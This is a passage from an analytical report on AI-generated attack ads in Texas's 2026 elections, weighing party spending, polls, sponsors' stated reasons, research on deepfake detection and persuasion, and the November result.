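Each party's share includes ads by allied groups. The same researchers had found less than $50,000 spent on AI ads in the whole 2024 campaign.

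They found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI labels and having staff watch for AI visuals. Their spending estimates came from AdImpact, an ad-tracking company. This method finds a deepfake of Talarico in a dress much more easily than an AI-made handshake. Vinny Minchillo, a Republican ad maker, told Shamy he had used AI for "a transition between two shots," which few viewers would notice. If Democrats preferred such subtle uses, the count exaggerates the gap between the parties in overall AI use. The count is more reliable for ads like Patrick's, because deepfakes of opponents are conspicuous and reporters write about them.

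Some of the growth since May also reflects a better search for ads, because the staff had only just begun their own review when the first count came out. The project was tracking paid advertising, so it may have missed free posts on X such as the football ad, which is not known to have run as a paid ad.

Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 81% to 12%. Bigger Republican budgets don't explain it either. In U.S. Senate races from September 28 to October 11, Republicans benefited from $267 million in ad spending and Democrats from $196 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). The Republican share was about 58% of the two-party total, but Republicans accounted for 88% of all spending on AI ads.

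The shares also obscure growth among Democrats. Multiplied out, they imply that Democratic AI ads rose from about six in May to about 26 in October. Republican AI ads grew faster and from a higher starting point, rising from about 23 to 178.

### Polls of the lieutenant governor's race

Pollsters find and weight respondents differently, so a change between two polls by the same pollster is more informative than a change between polls by different pollsters. The table therefore groups the polls by pollster. Each margin of error applies to one candidate's share, and the margin for the gap between the candidates is nearly twice as large.

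| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Margin of error (points) | Patrick | Goodwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Southern University | July 27–30 | 1,200 likely voters | ±2.8 | 46% | 39% |
| | September 15–19 | 1,800 likely voters | ±2.3 | 47% | 41% |
| | October 21–25 | 2,000 likely voters | ±2.2 | 49% | 45% |
| Texas Public Opinion Research | August 21–24 | 1,000 likely voters | ±3.3 | 47% | 41% |
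| | September 19–22 | 1,007 likely voters | ±3.6 | 47% | 44% |
| | October 15–18 | 969 likely voters | ±3.9 | 50% | 47% |
| University of Texas | June 5–12 | 1,200 registered voters | ±3.5 | 43% | 36% |
| | August 5–13 | 1,200 registered voters | ±2.8 | 42% | 35% |
| | September 25–October 5 | 861 likely voters | ±3.3 | 46% | 49% |
| ReconMR, with Texas A&M or Siena | June 1–4 | 807 likely voters | ±4.0 | 49% | 44% |
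| | July 27–30 | 619 likely voters | ±4.7 | 46% | 48% |
| | September 8–11 | 614 likely voters | ±4.3 | 46% | 47% |
| Stratus Intelligence (Republican) | September 22–24 | 865 likely voters | ±3.5 | 49% | 44% |
| University of Houston | October 10–14 | 2,000 likely voters | ±2.2 | 47% | 42% |

Most of these polls had shown little movement by the time Patrick posted the football ad on September 5. His lead in the University of Texas poll was seven points in both June and August. UT Tyler had him ahead by 47% to 42% in February, and FOX 4's *New polling shows Texas Republicans leading in several key statewide races* reported a six-point lead in late August. A simple average of the six polls from June through August puts Patrick five points ahead, about the same as his lead in the winter.

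The exception was the ReconMR series, in which Patrick's five-point lead in June became a two-point deficit in late July. A headline like FOX 26 Houston's *Patrick trails Democrat in Texas lieutenant governor’s race, new poll says* (2026) could worry a campaign. But a second poll taken on the same four days, with nearly twice as many respondents, had Patrick ahead by seven points.

In the eight polls taken after the ad, Patrick's average lead fell to just under three points. The University of Texas poll moved most, from Patrick ahead by seven to Goodwin ahead by three. Some of that swing may come from the pollster's switch from registered to likely voters. In *Democrats hold narrow leads or trail by small margins in Texas*, Simpson (2026) reported in mid-October that Republicans trailed Democrats in enthusiasm, which would matter more in a poll of likely voters.

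The Current was therefore right that the race was tight, at least by Patrick's standards. He had won by about ten points in 2022, and *Vikki Goodwin gives Dan Patrick a race for lieutenant governor* (Serrano, 2026) described this as his toughest race yet. The polls available when the ad came out give less support for "increasingly tight."

### The other two races

The Senate race doesn't fit the phrase either, because Paxton was already slightly behind. A Fox News poll of July 23–26 had Talarico ahead 51% to 48%, and another July poll had him up five points, according to FOX 4's *New poll gives Talarico slight lead over Paxton, shows governor’s race tied* (2026). The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) listed three more polls from around the time of the Bible ad, with Talarico up three points in one, up five in another, and down one in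 the third. Across all five polls, his lead averaged three points.

The charge of desperation is more plausible for Paxton, who was behind, than for Patrick, whose lead was shrinking, because a trailing candidate has more reason to take risks. But Paxton's dancing ad in January can't have been a response to Talarico's lead, since neither man had won his party's nomination yet.

In the race for governor, the Fox News poll found Abbott and Hinojosa tied in late July. The University of Texas poll in August had Abbott ahead by 45% to 40%, a wider lead than before, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas governor's race*. If Patrick's campaign chose the three Democrats in the football ad because of polls, the August poll was no new reason to include Hinojosa.

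### Cost, speed and professional rewards

Republican operatives gave a simpler explanation in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), saying that AI ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. FP1 Strategies, the consulting firm behind the Pomeranian ad, said its creative director, Trent Wisecup, produced it in one day. The article doesn't give a price. The firm was promoting its own services and may have left out some of the work, but even with a generous allowance for that, the ad would still have been much faster to make than a shoot with actors and animals.

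The ad also won four Reed Awards, prizes for political advertising. Consultants use such prizes to attract clients, so they had a reason to make AI ads regardless of the polls.

AI also helps campaigns make attack ads when an opponent's most quotable remarks exist only as text. Before AI, a campaign could put an old post on the screen and have a narrator read it. The NRSC could instead show Talarico apparently saying it to the camera, as the committee had done with Chuck Schumer during the 2025 government shutdown.

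Low cost probably mattered more to Paxton than to Patrick. Wesleyan's researchers found that Paxton's campaign spent almost nothing on ads from September 8 to 27, while outside groups accounted for 82.5% of the money in a race that drew more than $112 million in that period. By October 24, Patrick's campaign had spent about $39.8 million, more than 17 times as much as Goodwin's, and still had $11.3 million in the bank. He could have afforded a conventional ad, though he might not have been able to film three packed stadiums in time for Labor Day weekend.

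### Why Republicans more than Democrats

Both parties had access to cheap software, so cost alone can't explain the gap between them. In Rogelberg (2026), *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Travis Ridout, a political scientist who co-directs the Wesleyan project, attributed the gap to Republican leaders' support for AI, which he argued makes their voters more likely to react neutrally or favorably to AI ads.

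Polling partly supports Ridout's explanation. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cited a May New York Times/Siena survey in which 22% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats called AI mostly good, while 27% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats called it mostly bad. However, that question was about AI in general. When a foundation tied to the consultants' trade association asked likely voters about using AI to show an opponent saying something they never said, 95% called it unacceptable. That must include the great majority of Republicans, so the explanation works better for AI ads in general than for deepfakes of opponents.

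The habits of political professionals may matter more than those of voters. In a March survey by the trade association, 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic consultants said they used AI daily. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Google's Gemini.

Trump's White House, which regularly posts AI images and videos, also gave Republicans an example to follow. Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, released a deepfake of Democratic Senator Jon Ossoff in November 2025 and defended it by saying, "Our team is doing it just like the White House."

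### What the sponsors said

The sponsors do not mention polls in their published explanations, though a campaign worried about its polling would be unlikely to say so. Their most substantial defense is that some of the ads use a candidate's real words. Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, told Reuters that Democrats were "panicking after seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words."

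This is largely fair for the text of the March video, since Talarico did write the posts, but the performance was invented. The fake Talarico beams as he recites a post about "radicalized white men" and adds, "So true. So true." The video made Talarico seem proud of those lines in 2026, while the evidence showed only that he had posted them years before.

The same defense is weaker for Paxton's Bible ad. According to The Advocate, the ad took fragments of Talarico's real remarks out of context, changed some of the wording and joined them into a speech he never gave. The fake Talarico says that God created six genders, which goes back to a 2021 legislative debate where the real Talarico discussed variations in chromosomes. Talarico did once call himself "a Christian who hates Christianity," but the ad leaves out his explanation that he kept returning to the faith because of what Jesus taught.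 Paxton's campaign didn't answer when The Advocate asked why it hadn't used authentic footage.

Other sponsors gave different reasons. Collins's spokesman said the campaign wanted to get past "lopsided legacy media coverage." A spokesperson for Kat Wall said her campaign used AI only to make points it could document. Patrick's campaign continued to defend the ads as parody.

### Did the polls cause Patrick's ad?

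The argument that Republicans used AI attack ads out of desperation rests on the ads' risk. Some political operatives told Axios that deepfakes could backfire by making the sponsor look dishonest, and a candidate who feels safe has little reason to take that chance. Close races also attract more advertising of every kind, including AI ads. The Trump-aligned group MAGA Inc. planned to spend at least $10 million on the Texas Senate race, which Republicans hadn't expected to have to defend.

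Patrick's campaign doesn't seem to have treated AI as a last resort. He started using it in June, when both polls taken that month had him ahead, by five and seven points. Republicans elsewhere used it in primaries where no Democrat was a threat. In a Kentucky primary, one ad showed Representative Thomas Massie holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen, while ads supporting Massie showed his challenger abandoning Trump in a foxhole. Some of those primaries were close, so competition may well encourage AI attacks, but a Democratic surge can't have caused the attacks in those races. Totals by party don't show how much competition matters. Measuring that would require comparing Republicans with similar budgets in safe and close races.

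Polls are a better explanation for Patrick's choice of target. For most of the summer he attacked Talarico and didn't name Goodwin, which made sense while she was little known, because an attack would have given her publicity. He changed course in late August, about a month after the ReconMR poll put her ahead. The timing also fits an ordinary campaign calendar, since the fall campaign traditionally starts on Labor Day and many voters don't follow races closely before then.

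The Senate polls may have influenced Patrick as much as his own did. Serrano described Goodwin as benefiting from a political tailwind for Democrats up and down the ballot, and a popular Talarico could bring out voters for her too. That would explain why Patrick spent so much of the summer on Talarico, whom he wasn't running against, and why the football ad put all three Democrats together. Private polls may also have looked worse for Patrick than the public ones. Goodwin won by about six points, a margin no published poll had shown.

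## Whether such ads deceive or persuade voters

Most viewers probably knew that the scenes in the football ad never happened, but an ad can hurt a candidate without fooling anyone. In experiments, fake videos have changed what people think of someone even after a clear warning. Weaker evidence suggests that AI ads also hurt the campaigns behind them. Nobody measured any of these effects for the football ad, and Goodwin's victory on November 3 doesn't show whether the ad had any.

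Deception and persuasion can occur separately. A viewer who immediately recognizes the ad as fake may still like Goodwin less, or like Patrick less for posting it, or both.

### The iProov survey

The San Antonio Current reported Goodwin's complaint that viewers couldn't tell fact from fiction, then cited a survey in which fewer than 0.1% of people reliably identified deepfakes. The survey is real, but the figure is much less meaningful than it seems.

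The 0.1% figure comes from iProov's *Most Consumers Can’t Identify AI-Generated Fakes; Take the Deepfake Detection Test* (2025), a press release that was already 19 months old. The company showed 2,000 British and American consumers a mix of real and fake images and videos, and 0.1% of them, about two people, judged every item correctly. Someone who made one mistake counted the same as someone who got everything wrong.

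A perfect score is harder to get on a longer test, and the release gives neither the number of items nor the average score. If everyone had guessed at random on ten items, about 0.1% would have gotten them all right. The same share would have gotten a perfect score on 24 items if everyone had been right 75% of the time. The share of perfect scores therefore doesn't show whether people were guessing or usually right.

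iProov also sells biometric identity verification, and its release recommends that kind of technology as the solution. That doesn't make the result false, but it gave the company a reason to lead with the most alarming number. A more useful finding from the same survey is that participants were 36% less likely to identify a fake video correctly than a fake image.

### Independent tests of detection

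Average scores in other studies are much higher. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people each judged 20 clips and were right 75.3% of the time. At that rate, only about 0.3% of people would get all 20 right, so a very low figure like iProov's can come from a group that does fairly well. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 participants were right 80.8% of the time overall and 73.3% of the time on the fakes, but that sample is too small to show much about voters in general.

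Newer fakes are harder to spot. *DF26* (2026) tested people on a new collection of videos and two older ones. Over 232 sessions, participants labeled 30 clips each, half of them fake. They caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the older collections but only 52.6% in the new one, little better than guessing. Their accuracy on real clips was about the same for all three collections, which suggests that the new fakes had fewer visible flaws.

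This is good evidence that voters can no longer identify fake video by sight. But the clips were silent and five seconds long, while the football ad lasted 50 seconds and had dialogue, so viewers could recognize the jokes even if the faces looked real. The result applies better to fakes of believable events than to this ad.

Detection tests may also overstate how well people spot fakes in daily life, because participants know to look for them. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people who watched one deepfake and four real videos without a warning were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only real videos. When the researchers warned another group that at least one video was fake, only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else. Nearly half chose more than one video, so the warning may have made them suspicious of the real videos too. The football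 ad apparently lacked an AI label, so people who saw it on X over Labor Day weekend had no such warning.

Political loyalty also affects whether people believe a deepfake. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), about 200 people rated how believable statements in deepfakes of Joe Biden were, and Republicans gave higher ratings than Democrats or independents. If voters responded to the fake Goodwin in the same way, she was most convincing to people who already planned to vote for Patrick, which would have limited the votes he could gain through deception.

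### Influence on people who know a video is fake

The deepfake-confession experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky show how large this influence can be. In one, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video that appeared to be secretly filmed in a bar. Most heard an invented local official admit taking a bribe, but for a control group, noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Everyone then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

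| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Control video, with the confession inaudible | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, after a warning that this video was fake | 0.62 |
| Deepfake, after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, with no warning | 2.14 |

The specific warning removed roughly three-fifths of the video's influence, though that proportion is imprecise because each of these groups had fewer than 50 people. Cohen's d, a common measure of such differences, divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. On this scale, the gap between the specifically warned group and the control group was 0.60 in this experiment and 0.96 in an earlier one with 175 people.

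Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge the study's main weakness. Participants had to judge an invented man in an invented case, with little to go on except the video. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to accept, even though they knew the footage was fake.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people in Britain read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run. Most of them then watched an AI-generated podcast clip in which a woman claimed to have seen a local politician driving the car. Those who saw the clip thought the politician guiltier than those who only read the briefing, even if they had received a warning, though the warning substantially reduced the effect.

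This isn't independent confirmation, because Clark and Lewandowsky are among the coauthors. People were also warned only that the clip's content was "likely to be false," so they could reasonably give the accusation a little weight. The politician never appeared in the clip, whereas the football ad showed Goodwin saying made-up lines.

Studies of attitudes toward politicians are more relevant to the football ad than studies of guilt. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, describes two experiments in which deepfakes made viewers think worse of a politician. In one, the politician said something disrespectful. In the other, the politician said something out of line with their politics, and viewers thought worse of them even though they didn't find the video credible. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, similarly told Axios that people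 may still have negative feelings about a public figure after recognizing that an ad is synthetic.

The football ad could work this way, but political cartoons do too, so the effect may owe little to AI. The review cites two experiments in which people found misinformation more vivid and credible as a deepfake than as text alone or text with a photo. That suggests realistic video adds some credibility, but it doesn't show that an AI ad is more persuasive than an ordinary attack ad with actors or a narrator.

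The effect on real voters was probably much smaller than in the bribery experiments, because people already have opinions about real parties and politicians. In *False failures, real distrust*, a deepfake of an infrastructure failure made Americans only somewhat more distrustful of their government (d = 0.24) and had no detectable effect in Singapore. Goodwin was less well known than a national government, so opinions of her may have been easier to change, but most Texans knew her party.

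### Costs to the sponsor

The best evidence that AI attack ads hurt their sponsors comes from experiments with labeled ads. In Brennen's 2024 study with invented candidates, labels on attack ads made viewers think worse of the attacker. FiftyPlusOne described another study, from the foundation tied to the political consultants' trade association, in which researchers added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Voters trusted the videos with disclaimers less and were less receptive to their messages.

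FiftyPlusOne concluded that AI ads might backfire, but it gave no effect sizes. Viewers who distrust an ad may ignore it rather than turn against its sponsor, in which case the campaign has wasted its effort but lost no votes. Even without a label, some viewers of the football ad will have recognized the AI themselves or read about it in the news. They may have reacted as people do to a label, but neither study tested that.

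Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Ken Paxton would probably have done better to rely on Talarico's real quotes alone in his AI ad about him. She said Paxton risked associating himself with a wider backlash against AI. Patrick took the same risk, but he may not have had the same alternative, since nobody has identified a real quote from Goodwin behind the jokes about taxes.

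Most research on AI persuasion measures whether a message changes attitudes toward its subject, so it would miss cases where people think less of the campaign behind the message. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) argues for also studying how people judge campaigns that use AI. But it is about AI systems that contact voters, so its relevance to fake videos is limited.

Attacking Goodwin may also have given her useful publicity. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Vikki Goodwin Unseats Dan Patrick to Become Texas Lieutenant Governor* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune article, treated Patrick's decision to name her and release attack ads as a sign that her campaign was getting through to voters. His earlier challengers had struggled to draw that much attention from him. The football ad led to interviews in which Goodwin could discuss her platform.

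The ad may have had goals besides changing voters' minds. FiftyPlusOne speculated that AI ads are aimed less at ordinary voters than at online influencers who already support the candidate, and that the attention can bring in followers and donations. By that standard, the football ad's 907,000 views in its first week were a success.

### The result on November 3

Goodwin beat Patrick by 51.7% to 45.6%, a margin of about 599,000 votes. Patrick had won by ten points in 2022. The other two Democrats in the ad won by larger margins. Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott by 52.8% to 45.7%, and Talarico defeated Paxton by 55.1% to 43.0%.

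These are the latest counts. The speaker of the Texas House will certify the races for governor and lieutenant governor on January 12, 2027, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas elections aren’t official until they get certified. Here’s how it works* (2026).

Patrick conceded after midnight and blamed "a wave election in Texas and across the country." His statement, which the Gilmer Mirror published in full as *Patrick Election Night Statement* (2026), listed affordability, gas prices, data centers and 765-kilovolt power lines as issues that may have moved voters. It didn't mention his ads. Klibanoff's *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance* (2026) reported that Republicans lost every statewide race in Texas. That supports his explanation, although a losing candidate has an obvious reason to blame a national wave.

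One of Patrick's issues involves AI. Martin and Baddour (2026), in *Democrats’ Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform*, attributed part of the Democratic wave to public anger over the construction of data centers, many of which run AI systems. Republicans could therefore have lost votes to a backlash against AI even if none of them had posted a deepfake.

If the football ad had badly backfired, Patrick might have lost more ground than other Republicans did. The table compares the six state executive offices that were on the ballot in both 2022 and 2026. The swing is the total change in the margin, calculated before rounding.

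| Office | Republican margin in 2022 (points) | Democratic margin in 2026 (points) | Swing to Democrats (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | 9.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| Lieutenant governor | 10.3 | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Agriculture commissioner | 12.7 | 4.7 | 17.3 |
| Governor | 10.9 | 7.1 | 18.0 |
| Land commissioner | 14.0 | 4.5 | 18.5 |
| Comptroller | 15.4 | 5.1 | 20.6 |

Patrick's swing was the second smallest of the six, so there is no sign of a special penalty for his AI ads. But this doesn't show that the ads helped him or did no harm. He spent more than 17 times as much as Goodwin, which may have hidden a backlash. The races differed in many other ways, including how well known the candidates were.

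The ad almost certainly didn't decide the race. About 300,000 of Goodwin's voters would have had to switch to Patrick to erase her margin, so for the ad to have cost him the election, about that many people would have had to abandon him because of it. That is a third of the ad's views by September 11, and many of those views probably didn't come from Texas voters. A smaller effect, such as a few thousand votes in either direction, couldn't be detected in a total of 9.8 million.

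Opinion polls can't show whether the ad deceived or persuaded voters. Patrick's average lead shrank after he posted it, but the national wave could explain that just as well. No public poll of Texans appears to have included a question about the football ad, and no published analysis of the election appears to treat it as a factor in the result.

### A usable test

The most practical test would have been a randomized survey experiment in September, while the ad was new. Researchers could have recruited registered Texas voters and assigned each of them by chance to watch one of four videos:

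- the football ad as Patrick posted it
- the same ad with a prominent AI label
- an attack ad with the same claims about the three Democrats, but with a narrator and ordinary photographs
- an unrelated video about something other than politics

Afterward, everyone would answer the same questions about whether the footage was real, whether Goodwin wanted to raise taxes, what they thought of Goodwin and Patrick, and how they planned to vote. Comparing the football ad with the unrelated video would show the ad's total effect. Comparing it with the narrated ad would show how much of that effect came from the AI likenesses and jokes rather than the underlying attack. To separate the effect of the AI from that of the jokes, researchers would also need a version of the same script with lookalike actors. A second survey a week or two later would show whether any effect lasted, since political ads'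 effects often fade quickly.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in support for Patrick between two groups, the test would have needed about 4,400 people in each group, more than twice the size of the largest poll of the race. Differences in opinions of the candidates might be easier to detect, and asking people about their views before they watched would reduce the number of people needed.

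A field experiment would come closer to real campaigning. Patrick's campaign could have paid to show the ad in randomly chosen parts of Texas and later compared votes there with votes elsewhere. Posting it on X for everyone made that impossible, because the people who saw it were not a random group. Many probably already followed Patrick or Texas politics, so they would have differed from other voters even if the ad had no effect.

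Researchers with a saved copy could still run the survey, but it would no longer measure quite the same thing, because in September Goodwin was a challenger many Texans barely knew and she is now about to become lieutenant governor.
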